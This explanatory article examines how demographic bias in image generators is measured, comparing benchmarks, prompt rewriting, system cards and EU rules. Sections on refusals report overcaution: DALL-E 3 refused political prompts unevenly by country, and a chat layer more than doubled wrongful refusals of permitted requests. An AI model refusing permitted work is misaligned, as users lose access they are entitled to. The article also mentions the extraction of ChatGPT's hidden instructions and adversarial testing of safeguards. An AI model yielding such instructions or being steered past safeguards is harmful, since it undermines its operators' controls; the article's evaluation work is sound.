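The prompt-by-prompt scores also have a limitation, because they cannot show whether a generator links gender to job. A generator that drew 90 per cent men for both jobs would get the same scores as model A, although its choice of gender would not depend on the job. To detect such a link, the evaluator has to compare the share of men across prompts. The two shares are 80 percentage points apart in model A and equal in model B.

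### More than two groups

With three or more groups, the formulas can give conflicting results even on a single prompt. Suppose one generator splits its pictures evenly among four racial groups and never draws a fifth, while another draws one group in 44 per cent of its pictures and each of the other four in 14 per cent.

| Shares of the five groups (%) | Fairness Discrepancy | Largest gap | Normalised entropy | Ratio |
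|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 0 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 44, 14, 14, 14, 14 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.32 |

Fairness Discrepancy and the gap favour the generator that leaves a group out entirely. Entropy and the ratio favour the other one.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose entropy for *HoloFair*, a benchmark of demographic bias, because, they argue, linear statistics penalise a mild skew as much as the disappearance of a group. With two groups, a linear statistic penalises a fall in one group's share from 50 to 40 per cent as much as a fall from 10 per cent to zero. Entropy drops by 0.03 in the first case and by 0.47 in the second.

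This is an advantage, but a smaller one when there are many groups. The generator that never draws the fifth group still scores 0.86, and a reader who saw only that number would be unlikely to guess that a group was missing. The ratio falls to 0, but it would also be 0 for a generator that drew only one of the five groups.

### How many pictures a verdict needs

If a generator draws 45 women and 55 men in 100 pictures, it passes a four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.82. Another 100 pictures from the same generator could easily contain 40 women, or 50. The usual 95 per cent interval for the true share of women runs from about 35 to 55 per cent, which puts the ratio of women to men between about 0.54 and 1.21. The result is therefore consistent with a generator that draws nearly two men for every woman or one that draws more women than men.

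A test this small makes errors in both directions. A perfectly even generator would fail about 27 per cent of the time, because by chance it would draw fewer than 45 or more than 55 women. If the test covered 20 job titles and required a pass on each, the same generator would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. A generator that draws women 40 per cent of the time, for a true ratio of 0.67, would pass on a given job about 18 per cent of the time.

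More pictures help, but the number needed depends on how close the result is to the limit. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a share of 44.4 per cent. If the sample split evenly, about 310 pictures would be enough to put the whole interval above 44.4 per cent. If the share came out at 45 per cent, the evaluator would need about 31,000.

Small samples also make generators look more biased on average. The gap between two groups can't be negative, so chance deviations in either direction increase it. A perfectly even generator has an average gap of 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt and 0.08 with 100. Averaging over hundreds of prompts doesn't remove this error. Two benchmarks that use different numbers of pictures per prompt can therefore give the same generator different scores, even if the classifier makes no errors.

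### HoloFair and its combined index

Chen and colleagues tested eight image generators with prompts for a close-up portrait of one person. In 300 of the prompts, the person was simply "a person". Another 450 added one of nine descriptions, such as "aggressive", "gentle", "poor" or "successful", based on a psychological theory that people judge social groups by warmth and competence. Each generator made 20 pictures per prompt, which gave 6,000 neutral portraits and 1,000 for each description. Software then labeled every face by gender, age (three bands) and race (five groups).

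The index starts with normalised entropy for each attribute. On neutral prompts, SDXL scores 0.997 for gender, 0.652 for age and 0.844 for race. Chen and colleagues multiply the three and take the cube root, which gives 0.819. They prefer this geometric mean to an ordinary average because a very low score on one attribute pulls it down further. They repeat the calculation for each of the nine descriptions and take the 10th percentile of the results, a nearly worst case. For SDXL this is 0.287. The combined index is the geometric mean of the two figures:

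$$\text{MGBI} = \sqrt{0.819 \times 0.287} = 0.484$$

Higher is better for all three columns in the table.

| Model | Neutral prompts | Nearly worst description | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-dev | 0.686 | 0.670 | 0.678 |
| Show-o | 0.701 | 0.601 | 0.649 |
| Bagel | 0.615 | 0.500 | 0.555 |
| SANA-1.5 | 0.782 | 0.382 | 0.547 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.748 | 0.369 | 0.526 |
| Harmon | 0.532 | 0.466 | 0.498 |
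| SDXL | 0.819 | 0.287 | 0.484 |
| Blip3-o | 0.403 | 0.186 | 0.274 |

SDXL ranks as the fairest of the eight models on neutral prompts but seventh on the combined index. For "a person" it draws men and women almost equally often, but for "a successful person" its gender entropy falls to 0.469, a nine-to-one split. Entropy doesn't show which gender is in the majority. Flux1-dev ranks only fifth on neutral prompts but first on the combined index, because descriptions like "successful" hardly affect it. Its scores for the nine descriptions range from 0.67 to 0.73, while SDXL's range from 0.26 to 0.73.

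This is good evidence against testing with neutral prompts alone, and the gap between Flux1-dev and SDXL is too large to be sampling noise. The rankings in the middle of the table are less secure because they depend on which descriptions were tested, and the theory doesn't specify which words to use or how many. The 10th percentile of nine numbers lies between the lowest two, so two descriptions determine each model's value in that column. For both SDXL and SANA-1.5, the two are "successful" and "aggressive". Recomputing the index from the published scores without those two words raises SDXL from 0.48 to 0.54 and SANA-1.5 from 0.55 to 0.61, which moves SANA-1.5 ahead of Bagel.

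The doctor-and-nurse problem can also occur within a single description, because each description covers several paraphrases. The pictures for "successful", for example, come from prompts that include "accomplished", "wealthy" and "an executive". If a generator drew mostly men for one paraphrase and mostly women for another, the pooled 1,000 pictures would look balanced.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

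Jin and colleagues, whose skin-tone classifier came up earlier, used it in a benchmark of nine generators called INFELM. They wrote 246 prompts on six subjects, among them jobs, wealth, education and crime ("a Harvard student", "a thief"), and generated 100 pictures for each. Their bias score adds up the distances between the actual and the target shares and divides by the largest total possible:

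$$b = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k |p_k - t_k|$$

The score runs from 0 for a perfect match with the target to 1 for a generator that draws only one group. With two genders and an even target, the score equals the largest gap. DALL-E 3 did best on gender, at 0.360, and Openjourney v4 did best on skin tone, at 0.435. DALL-E 3 had the lowest average across the two attributes, at 0.477, and RealisticVision v6.0 had the highest, at 0.839.

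Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, covered far more generators, 103 in all, but measured something else. They had each generator make three pictures of each of 100 random objects. A captioning program described the pictures, and software compared the objects in the captions with those in the prompts. The score combines how evenly the unrequested objects are distributed, how badly the objects shown match those requested, and how often a classifier fails to recognise the requested object. If someone asks for an apple and gets an apple on a tree, the tree counts against the generator. The score does not include gender or skin tone, so a buyer can't use the ranking to find out how a generator depicts women. Vice and colleagues argue, perhaps rightly, that social biases are one manifestation of a model's broader biases, so it makes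 sense to characterise the broader ones first.

| | Chen and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Vice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Gender, age, race | Gender, five bands of skin tone | Objects |
| Prompts | 750 portraits, neutral or with a description | 246 on jobs, wealth, crime and so on | 100 random objects |
| Pictures per prompt | 20 | 100 | 3 |
| Statistic | Combined entropy index | Scaled distance from target | Logarithmic score from three object measures |
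| Target | Equal shares | Equal shares | No demographic target |
| Pass mark | None | 0.2 | None |
| Least biased | Flux1-dev | DALL-E 3 | Inkpunk-Diffusion |

The three studies have different winners, but they tested few of the same models, and two studies can agree on a winner only if both tested it. Jin and colleagues' INFELM and Vice and colleagues' study of 103 models have five generators in common. From least to most biased, Jin and colleagues rank them Stable Diffusion 2.1, 1.4 and 1.5, then Openjourney v4 and RealisticVision v6.0. Vice and colleagues rank them Openjourney v4, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 1.4, RealisticVision v6.0 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The rank correlation is 0.2, which for five models is no evidence of agreement.

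Even the shared order of the three Stable Diffusion versions may be luck. In Vice and colleagues' list, where lower scores are better, versions 2.1 and 1.4 are only 0.06 apart. The list also contains two uploads that, going by their names, are the same model, Juggernaut Reborn. One scores −1.91 and comes 13th, while the other scores −1.51 and comes 57th. That gap is about seven times the one between the two Stable Diffusion versions. The uploads ran with different schedulers (the procedure that removes noise step by step), which may have caused the difference, or 300 pictures may be too few for a stable score.

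The results conflict more sharply on whether newer models are less biased. Vice and colleagues report that general-purpose models have improved over time, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large does better than version 1.5 on their score. Chen and colleagues' index ranks the two in the opposite order, with 0.655 for the older model and 0.526 for the newer one. Both results can be right, because the newer model may add fewer stray objects to a picture of an apple and still draw a narrower range of people when a prompt includes the word "successful".

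The studies by Chen and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, which both measure demographics, seem to agree better. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the only model they share, but both also tested a version of Flux and a version of SDXL. In both studies, Flux and Stable Diffusion 1.5 score close together, and SDXL does clearly worse. This is encouraging, though the studies used different versions of Flux and SDXL.

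Other benchmarks have tried to separate kinds of bias instead of combining them. *FAIntbench* (2024) classifies biases by how they manifest, how visible they are, and which acquired attributes (such as a job) and protected attributes (such as race) they involve. It tested seven generators and checked the results with human evaluators. *BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) kept a four-part scheme, extended the test to eight generators and used multimodal language models for the labelling. It criticises existing studies for mixing up different types of bias, and the comparison above supports this criticism, since a number called "bias" can refer to the gender of executives or to a tree behind an apple.

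*FAIntbench* also raised the question of whether distillation, which trains a faster model to imitate a slower one, affects bias. The scores for 103 models show no consistent pattern. SDXL-Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL, has a worse score than the original (−1.29 against −1.45), but SD-Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, has a better one (−2.00 against −1.69). These are also object scores, and both differences are smaller than the one between the two copies of Juggernaut Reborn.

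### One model, four kinds of wording

Comparisons between benchmarks change many things at once, but Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, kept the model fixed and changed how they asked. Their audit tested text rather than images. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, write about a man or a woman who was Christian or Muslim and worked as a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher.

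The audit used four families of prompts to request the same content in different forms: a description of a job applicant, a short story, a list of points about an incident at work, and a personnel memo assessing a candidate. Each family had five paraphrases. With two settings for how random the model's word choice was and five random seeds, the audit produced 3,200 texts. A program flagged any text that contained one of twelve words, including "submissive", "emotional", "quiet" and "radical". The table shows the share of flagged texts for the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

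| Prompt family | Highest group rate | Lowest group rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.060 |
| Story | 0.230 | 0.135 | 0.095 |
| Workplace incident | 0.130 | 0.015 | 0.115 |
| Personnel memo | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

Suppose an auditor fails a model if any group's rate exceeds 5 per cent. All four groups exceed that threshold with stories and none does with memos, so the same model passes or fails depending on a choice that many auditors wouldn't think to report.

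Which prompt family looks worst also depends on the statistic. The story prompts have the highest rate for any single group, but the incident prompts have the largest gap between groups. The group with the highest rate is Muslim men in three of the families and Christian men in the job-applicant family.

The model is not the only source of this variation. Stories are longer than the other texts, and a story can call an office "quiet" or a farewell "emotional" without stereotyping anyone. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that their word list is crude and that each family affects the vocabulary in its own way. Each rate is also based on only 200 texts, so 0.065 and 0.040 correspond to 13 and 8 flagged texts. Those two families fall on opposite sides of the 5 per cent line, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. In a separate run with fixed prompts, changing only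 the seeds moved the highest group rate between 0.094 and 0.125. The difference between 0.230 and 0.040 is far too large for chance to explain.

There is less evidence on wording for images. Vladimirova and colleagues cite work by Teo and colleagues in which replacing "a person" with "one person" changed the demographic mix in SDXL and DALL-E 3. They give no figures, so it is unclear whether the change would have altered a verdict, but the case is striking because the two phrases mean the same thing. The nine descriptions in HoloFair show that a single added word can shift the mix a great deal, but "a successful person" is a different request from "a person", and a user might expect a different answer. There seems to be no image audit on the scale of the text one, with several equivalent wordings of each request and enough pictures for each wording.

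### A target is not a threshold

A fairness threshold sets how far a generator's output may depart from a fairness target, such as half men and half women, and still pass. An evaluator who has only a target can report that one generator is closer to it than another, but can't say whether either is close enough to pass.

Smith and colleagues found that most research on image generators sets a target but no threshold, or reports a bias without setting either. They name INFELM as one of the two clearest examples of a threshold. Their distinction between targets and thresholds isn't perfectly sharp. They list Naik and Nushi's comparison with the American workforce under targets in one place and under thresholds in another, presumably because it counted how many occupations fell within a band of 5 percentage points but never said how many should.

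INFELM shows how setting a threshold can go wrong. Jin and colleagues require a bias score below 0.2 and present this as an application of the four-fifths rule, but it is more lenient. A split of 59 to 41 scores 0.18 and passes, although the ratio of the smaller share to the larger is only 0.69, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. The discrepancy is larger for skin tone. If a generator drew one of the five bands in 5 per cent of its pictures and split the rest evenly over the other four, it would score 0.19 and pass with a ratio of 0.21. Jin and colleagues also state a stricter rule, that each group's share must be within a fifth of its target. For gender, this sets practically the same limit as the score threshold. For skin tone, it requires every band to have between 16 and 24 per cent, so the band with 5 per cent would fall far short.

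None of this affects their own results, because all nine generators scored at least 0.36 on both gender and skin tone and would have failed under any of these versions. But a better generator could pass or fail depending on which sentence of the paper the auditor applied. Jin and colleagues also use the 0.2 limit for prompts that name a group, such as "a female lawyer", where it means that at least 80 per cent of the pictures must show what the prompt asked for. On these prompts, all nine generators pass on gender, with error rates below 7 per cent, but fail on skin tone.

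Most papers probably lack a threshold because they only need to show that a bias exists or that a debiasing method improved a number. Smith and colleagues accept the lack of a threshold for diagnosis, early benchmarks and comparisons between models. But they want one fixed in advance when somebody claims that a model is fair or has to decide whether to approve it for use. They warn that without a threshold, any reduction in a gap can be presented as success.

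Chen and colleagues' own debiasing method illustrates the risk. It raised the combined index of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.521 to 0.677, a large gain, but there is no pass mark to compare it with. Gender balance also worsened for "successful", where the entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.31, which means the rarer gender's share of the pictures fell from about 8 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent. A threshold for each prompt would have revealed this decline, which isn't visible in the combined index.

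A missing threshold may also explain part of the disagreement over DALL-E 2. Bakr's team called its gender bias slight without stating a threshold. Lee and colleagues ranked it poorly, but a ranking doesn't show how large the bias is, so the two verdicts don't strictly contradict each other.

Setting a threshold is harder than choosing a formula, because someone has to justify accepting 45 per cent women but rejecting 44 per cent. The four-fifths rule is convenient mainly because it is an existing threshold.

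A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose a regulator adopts a ratio of 0.8 and fails a generator only when the whole 95 per cent interval lies beyond the limit. A generator that draws 40 women and 60 men in 100 pictures passes. If the regulator instead requires the whole interval to lie within the limit, even a generator that draws 50 women and 50 men fails.

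## Whether the model or the product is being tested

When a person asks a chatbot for a picture of "a doctor", other software may reword the request before it reaches the image model, refuse it, or discard the finished picture. Each of these steps can change who appears in the pictures users see. The served system is the whole product, including the model and these steps. Two evaluators can reach different verdicts on what they both call the same generator because one tested the served system and the other tested only the model.

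### From the user's words to the picture

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the safety layers around the image generator that the company added to ChatGPT that March. The user's request first reaches a chat model, which can refuse it or pass a request on to the image tool. Classifiers then check that request and can block it. If it is not blocked, the image model generates the picture, and a second set of checks determines whether the user sees it.

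The chat model, or another language model in its place, can also rewrite the prompt, turning a short request into a paragraph with a setting, clothes and lighting. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that users usually can't switch this off. Some companies show the rewritten prompt to developers who use their programming interface (API), but not to people who use the website.

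Companies have used these layers to change who appears in images. According to *A Friendly Face* (2023), OpenAI extended DALL-E 2 to diversify the people in its pictures when a prompt such as "a portrait of a teacher" left them unspecified. The newsletter article *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement of the change to July 2022 and reports that Derek Leben obtained some of ChatGPT's hidden instructions in December 2023. These instructions told the chatbot to give people in image descriptions a gender and an ancestry, and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability", a rule that was gone a month later.

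Instructions extracted from a chatbot are not the best evidence, but the rewritten prompts that Urman and colleagues collected from DALL-E 3 in January 2025 support the same conclusion. One changed "a family" to an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler, so DALL-E 3 was still adding ancestries a year after the rule stopped being visible.

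Suppose an image model draws women in only 10 per cent of its pictures of "a doctor", but gets the gender right 97 per cent of the time when the prompt specifies one. A rewriter adds "female" to half of the requests and "male" to the other half. The share of women in the pictures becomes

$$0.5 \times 0.97 + 0.5 \times 0.03 = 0.50$$

An evaluator who tests the chatbot finds an even split. Another evaluator tests a careers app that a developer built directly on the model and finds a severe skew, with 10 women in 100 pictures. Both results are correct for the system each evaluator tested.

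A rewriter of this kind has to recognise the requests it should change. If it missed one in five, the share of women would fall to 42 per cent, which is too low to pass a four-fifths test. The model also has to follow the added words. One generator in Naik and Nushi's study drew women in 60 per cent of its pictures of "a male administrative assistant". If every request for a female assistant produced a woman, 80 per cent of the assistants it drew after rewriting would still be women.

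### The WORLDVIEW study

Rewriting prompts can also introduce bias. To find out what rewriters add, Urman and colleagues built WORLDVIEW, a set of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The baseline was 280 short English prompts about everyday life, such as "a living room", with 20 for each of 14 subjects from housing to politics. They adapted each prompt to 31 pairings of a country and a language, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian, and had native speakers check the translations. They sent all the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and kept the pictures and the rewritten prompts.

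The analysis has three steps. The first measures how much a rewritten prompt changes when the user names a country. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the rewritten baseline prompt and the rewritten country prompt, so 0 means no difference. The United States had the lowest average on all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind.

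A high score is not necessarily a fault, since a living room in Finland should differ from one whose country is unspecified. Urman and colleagues focus on the asymmetry, which suggests that the rewriters default to something close to America. But most of the other countries were paired with a language other than English, so translation may explain part of the distance.

The second step tests whether a rewriter reaches for the same few words whatever the subject. For each country, the researchers list the words the rewriter added and pick out those that are common for that country but rare for others. Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive in this sense. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the ten most distinctive words. The flattening score is their average:

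$$\text{flattening} = \frac{\text{prevalence} + \text{spread}}{2}$$

Switzerland and the Nordic countries scored highest. Only 15 to 22 per cent of the words added for them were distinctive, but the top ten appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of prompts.

Urman and colleagues say that flattening requires both high prevalence and high spread, and that they averaged the two with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean to penalise an imbalance between them. But the arithmetic mean penalises imbalance less than the geometric mean does. A country with a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.90 scores 0.54, ahead of one with 0.35 and 0.60, which scores 0.475. With a geometric mean, the first would score 0.40 and the second 0.46. Switzerland's place near the top therefore depends partly on the formula, though words that appear in nine out of ten prompts are a problem under either one.

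In the third step, the researchers read the 20 most distinctive words for each country and judged whether they were stereotypes. Finland's included "snow", "pine" and "birch", even in prompts about advertising or politics. Egypt's included "pyramid" and "sphinx", and Mexico's included "sombrero" and "mariachi". DALL-E 3 rewrote "an opposition politician in Australia" as a scene with the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in front. No panel of Finns or Egyptians rated the words, and Urman and colleagues accept that people from these countries might judge them differently, though most Australians would probably agree that the koala is a stereotype.

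None of this proves that the rewriter changes the pictures, because the image model might have added a koala anyway. To test this, Urman and colleagues used the prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, both in their original form and as rewritten by GPT-Image-1.5's rewriting layer. They gave both versions to two open models that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. A vision-language model described each picture, and the researchers compared the descriptions. Each image model drew both versions of a prompt with the same settings, so its own biases should affect both equally.

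The rewritten prompts moved the pictures further from the baseline for all four countries on Flux and for three of the four on SDXL. The table shows how often some of the words appeared in the descriptions of Flux's pictures.

| Country | Word in the description | Original prompts (%) | Rewritten prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "union" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7 | 40.1 |
| United Kingdom | "rain" | 0.0 | 8.8 |
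| Australia | "desert" | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| United States | "suburban" | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| India | "kurta" | 7.8 | 16.7 |

This is good evidence that rewriting causes stereotyping. The individual words are more convincing than the overall distances, because a rewritten prompt is much longer than the original and any added detail could move a picture away from the baseline. The flattening scores for the pictures also rose in every case, but a few of the published values exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. If the researchers reported the sum instead, the scores would still have risen.

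India was a partial exception. Both models drew bindis, dhotis and curry when given the original prompts, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Across the three commercial systems, 33 to 46 per cent of the distinctive words in the picture descriptions were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The image models may have supplied much of the rest.

The causal test covers four English-speaking countries and one rewriter. A smaller follow-up on Switzerland separated the effect of language from that of rewriting and found that rewriting still added fondue and lederhosen. Urman and colleagues had to choose a rewriter for GPT-Image-1.5 and used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, but ChatGPT users may get a different one. WORLDVIEW did not measure gender or skin tone, though the researchers note that the same design would work for both.

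### When no picture comes back

Most scores in this field are computed from pictures, so they leave out refused requests. Vladimirova and colleagues argue that evaluators should count refusals as results, because refusals determine who can use the product. They cite language-model studies in which refusal rates differed with the gender, nationality, religion or sexual orientation of the group in the request.

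WORLDVIEW reports that DALL-E 3 failed to produce a picture for 152 of 8,960 prompts, or 1.7 per cent. The refusals were concentrated in the political prompts, where the rate was 72 per cent for China, 66 per cent for Taiwan, 52 per cent for Ukraine (with prompts in Ukrainian) and 50 per cent for Russia, but below 17 per cent for the English-speaking countries.

The other two systems did better. Imagen 4 produced a picture for every prompt. GPT-Image-1.5 refused 105 prompts, but no more than a fifth in any subject, and there were no large differences between countries. Unequal refusal is therefore avoidable in these products, and a buyer could reasonably ask for evidence about it.

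These figures probably understate how often users are refused, because the researchers tried each refused request up to five times (and up to 25 times for DALL-E 3). If a system refused each attempt independently 80 per cent of the time, five attempts would still produce a picture about two times in three, but an ordinary user might give up after the first. The main WORLDVIEW scores also leave out the refused prompts, so DALL-E 3's scores for China cover only the prompts that produced images.

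Leaving refused prompts out of the average can even make a product look as if it has improved. Suppose a generator has a gender gap of 0.2 on each of eight job titles and 0.9 on each of two others, for an average of 0.34. If the developer adds a filter that refuses the two worst titles, the average falls to 0.2, although the pictures for the other eight are the same as before.

OpenAI's figures from 2025 show how much results depend on which layer is tested. On prompts from outside testers trying to get around the safeguards, the classifiers alone wrongly refused 5.9 per cent of permitted requests. With the chat model's refusals added, that rate rose to 14.4 per cent, while the rate of unsafe output fell from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent. An evaluator who bypassed the chat model would have missed more than half of the wrongful refusals. On prompts that reflected ordinary use, the wrongful refusal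 rates were 0.4 per cent without the chat model's refusals and 0.7 per cent with them. OpenAI did not break these figures down by the group in the request, so they cannot show whether the extra refusals fell equally on everyone.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

Developers often release a new generator with a system card or model card, which describes the generator and reports test results. OpenAI's 2025 card contains fairly detailed results on bias. The company used neutral prompts for individuals ("a doctor") and groups ("three construction workers"), sampled each prompt 20 times, and compared its new generator, 4o image generation, with DALL-E 3.

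For individuals, men made up 79 per cent of the people generated by the new generator and 86 per cent of those generated by DALL-E 3. OpenAI also reported that 46 per cent of prompts to the new generator produced more than one gender across 20 samples, so for more than half of the prompts all 20 samples showed the same gender. The average entropy was 0.27, about what a 95 to 5 split would give, while a 79 to 21 split would give 0.74. The skew within a typical prompt was therefore much stronger than the overall share of men suggests, and some prompts must have produced mostly women.

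OpenAI concluded that the new generator was less biased than DALL-E 3 on all its metrics. The summary numbers support this, but they don't show how some groups' shares changed. The share of individuals who were white fell from 90 to 67 per cent, and the Black share rose from 0 to 19 per cent. But the East Asian share fell from 7 to 2 per cent, and neither generator produced a measurable share of Southeast Asian people or people with very dark skin.

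OpenAI set no target for these tests and wrote that its data do not imply a single correct balance. But it treats higher entropy as progress, so it counts a move towards equal shares as an improvement. It did set a target of 100 per cent for historical prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the people should match the expected attributes, presumably with Google's trouble over Gemini in mind. The new generator matched them 97 per cent of the time and DALL-E 3 did so 92 per cent of the time.

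According to a footnote in the card, ChatGPT sometimes didn't call DALL-E 3, so OpenAI rescaled the shares to add up to 100 per cent. Readers can't tell how many requests never reached the image generator or whether they had anything in common. The rescaled shares of men and women in DALL-E 3's pictures of groups add up to only 96 per cent, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

The later OpenAI cards, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, report how well the product blocks forbidden images but contain no results on how groups appear. Two Google DeepMind cards, *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), also lack such results. They concentrate on quality and compare Google's generators with named competitors on human preference, with margins of error. Both list Google's safety policies and refer readers to the underlying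 language model's card for more on ethics.

| Card | Attributes of people | Prompts | Statistic | Target | Threshold | Layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 4o, neutral prompts | Gender, race, skin tone | Individuals and groups, 20 samples each | Shares, entropy, share of prompts with mixed results | None | None | Chat model included for DALL-E 3, unclear for 4o |
| OpenAI, 4o, historical prompts | Those expected from the prompt | Populations such as the founding fathers | Share of matches | Always match | None | Unclear |
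| OpenAI, Images 2.0 | No results | Attempts to get forbidden images | Share of forbidden images caught | Not applicable | Not applicable | Prompt and image checks, separately and together |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 | No results | Attempts to get forbidden images | Share of prompts that led to a forbidden image | Not applicable | Not applicable | All safety layers together |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro Image | No results | Image-making and editing | Human preference | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unclear |
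| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | No results | Image-making and editing | Human preference | Not applicable | Not applicable | With and without web search |

A buyer can compare only the table's bias results for 4o image generation and DALL-E 3, because OpenAI ran both on the same prompts. The closest match between companies is with Google's older report on Imagen 3, which measures the share of prompts whose pictures all fall into one category, the complement of OpenAI's share of mixed results. But this statistic depends heavily on the number of pictures per prompt. A generator that draws 95 per cent men for a prompt will produce an all-male set of 20 about 36 per cent of the time and an all-male set of 100 less than 1 per cent of the time. The two companies would have to use the same prompts, number of samples and labels for their results to be comparable.

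Independent tests don't settle the matter. Jin and colleagues' gender score of 0.360 for DALL-E 3 implies that neither gender made up more than about 68 per cent of the people they counted, whereas OpenAI found that men made up 86 per cent of the people in pictures of individuals. The two teams used different prompts and labels, and may have reached the model through different layers. Without the rewritten prompts, nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap.

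OpenAI already reports its safety results in roughly the way a buyer would want for bias. For Images 2.0, 685 of 3,112 test images broke the company's rules. The check on finished images caught 598 of them and the check on prompts caught another 60, so 27 got past both. OpenAI also reports separate results for the standard mode and a "thinking" mode that reasons before drawing. Before filtering, 22.0 per cent of images broke the rules in standard mode, compared with 6.7 per cent in thinking mode, because OpenAI had trained that mode to turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones. If the mode can change the pictures that much, a bias result for "ChatGPT Images 2.0" would need to specify the mode too.

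### Products that change under the auditor

A result also needs a date. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google began moving its image tool Google Pics to a new model on 16 November 2026 and expected the change to take up to three days. Google announced this change, but an audit of Google Pics from early November still describes a different generator under the same name, and two auditors who tested the product on 17 November could have used different models.

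Changes to hidden instructions are harder to notice. The "EQUAL probability" rule disappeared between December 2023 and January 2024, and outsiders know this only because somebody extracted the text twice. A change like that could alter the mix of people in all pictures made from neutral prompts, even if the image model stays the same.

Auditors can sometimes detect such a change by repeating the same prompts every month, but they can't easily find its cause. Urman and colleagues ran their causal test on SDXL and Flux because these open models let them bypass rewriting. They could not switch off the rewriter in DALL-E 3 or Imagen 4 to see what the image model produced from the user's own words, but the companies could.

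Researchers can also lose access to the rewritten prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image generator, which also rewrites prompts. Around March 2026, before they could collect the data, xAI stopped returning the rewritten text and now leaves that field empty.

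## What existing rules ask for

Outsiders learn about bias in an image generator mostly from what its developer chooses to publish. Laws and procurement rules could change this. A rule would give buyers or regulators a usable test only if it specified a measure, a fairness target, a fairness threshold and the layer to test (the model alone or the served system). Neither the European Union nor the United States government has specified all four for image generators. New York City has gone further than either, but only for hiring software.

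### Image generators as general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains two sets of duties that can involve bias in an image generator. One applies to general-purpose AI models, whatever people use them for, and the other to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a text-to-image model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition). This threshold is only a guide, because a model above it may be too narrow to count and a model below it may count if it is versatile enough.

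The provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. It must also give documentation to businesses that build products on the model. The Act's annex on technical documentation mentions bias once, where its list of facts about the data includes methods for detecting identifiable biases "where applicable". A provider may therefore have to describe how it looked for bias in its data, but it doesn't have to count who appears in the pictures.

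These duties also leave several gaps:

- Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from both kinds of documentation, and researchers audit many openly released generators.
- A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Debiasing papers have changed a generator's gender mix drastically by fine-tuning, and a company could presumably make the mix worse just as easily.
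- The duties attach to the model. A prompt rewriter that another company adds to its own product may not appear in the documentation at all.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". This class starts at $10^{25}$ operations, a hundred times the first threshold, but the Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. No standard protocol exists for demographic bias in generated images, so a provider that wanted to test for it would have to pick one of the many benchmarks or write its own.

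The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can penalise a provider for missing documentation, but it would have much more trouble penalising one that accurately reports in its documentation that 97 of 100 generated images of chief executives show men.

### High-risk uses

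Providers of high-risk systems have a more demanding duty to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This duty is part of the Act's rules on training, validation and testing data, so it mainly covers the data sets used to develop a system. It sets no numerical threshold for bias, and it isn't obvious that a skewed set of pictures of engineers would have any of those three effects.

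Whether a generator falls under this duty depends on its use. Luna and colleagues class pictures for police forensic work as high-risk, pictures for public health campaigns and the media as limited-risk, and classroom or creative pictures as minimal-risk. The same model with the same gender skew could belong in any of these classes. Pictures for a public body's careers leaflet would probably not be high-risk, so the body could buy the more biased of two generators without anyone having to test the pictures for bias.

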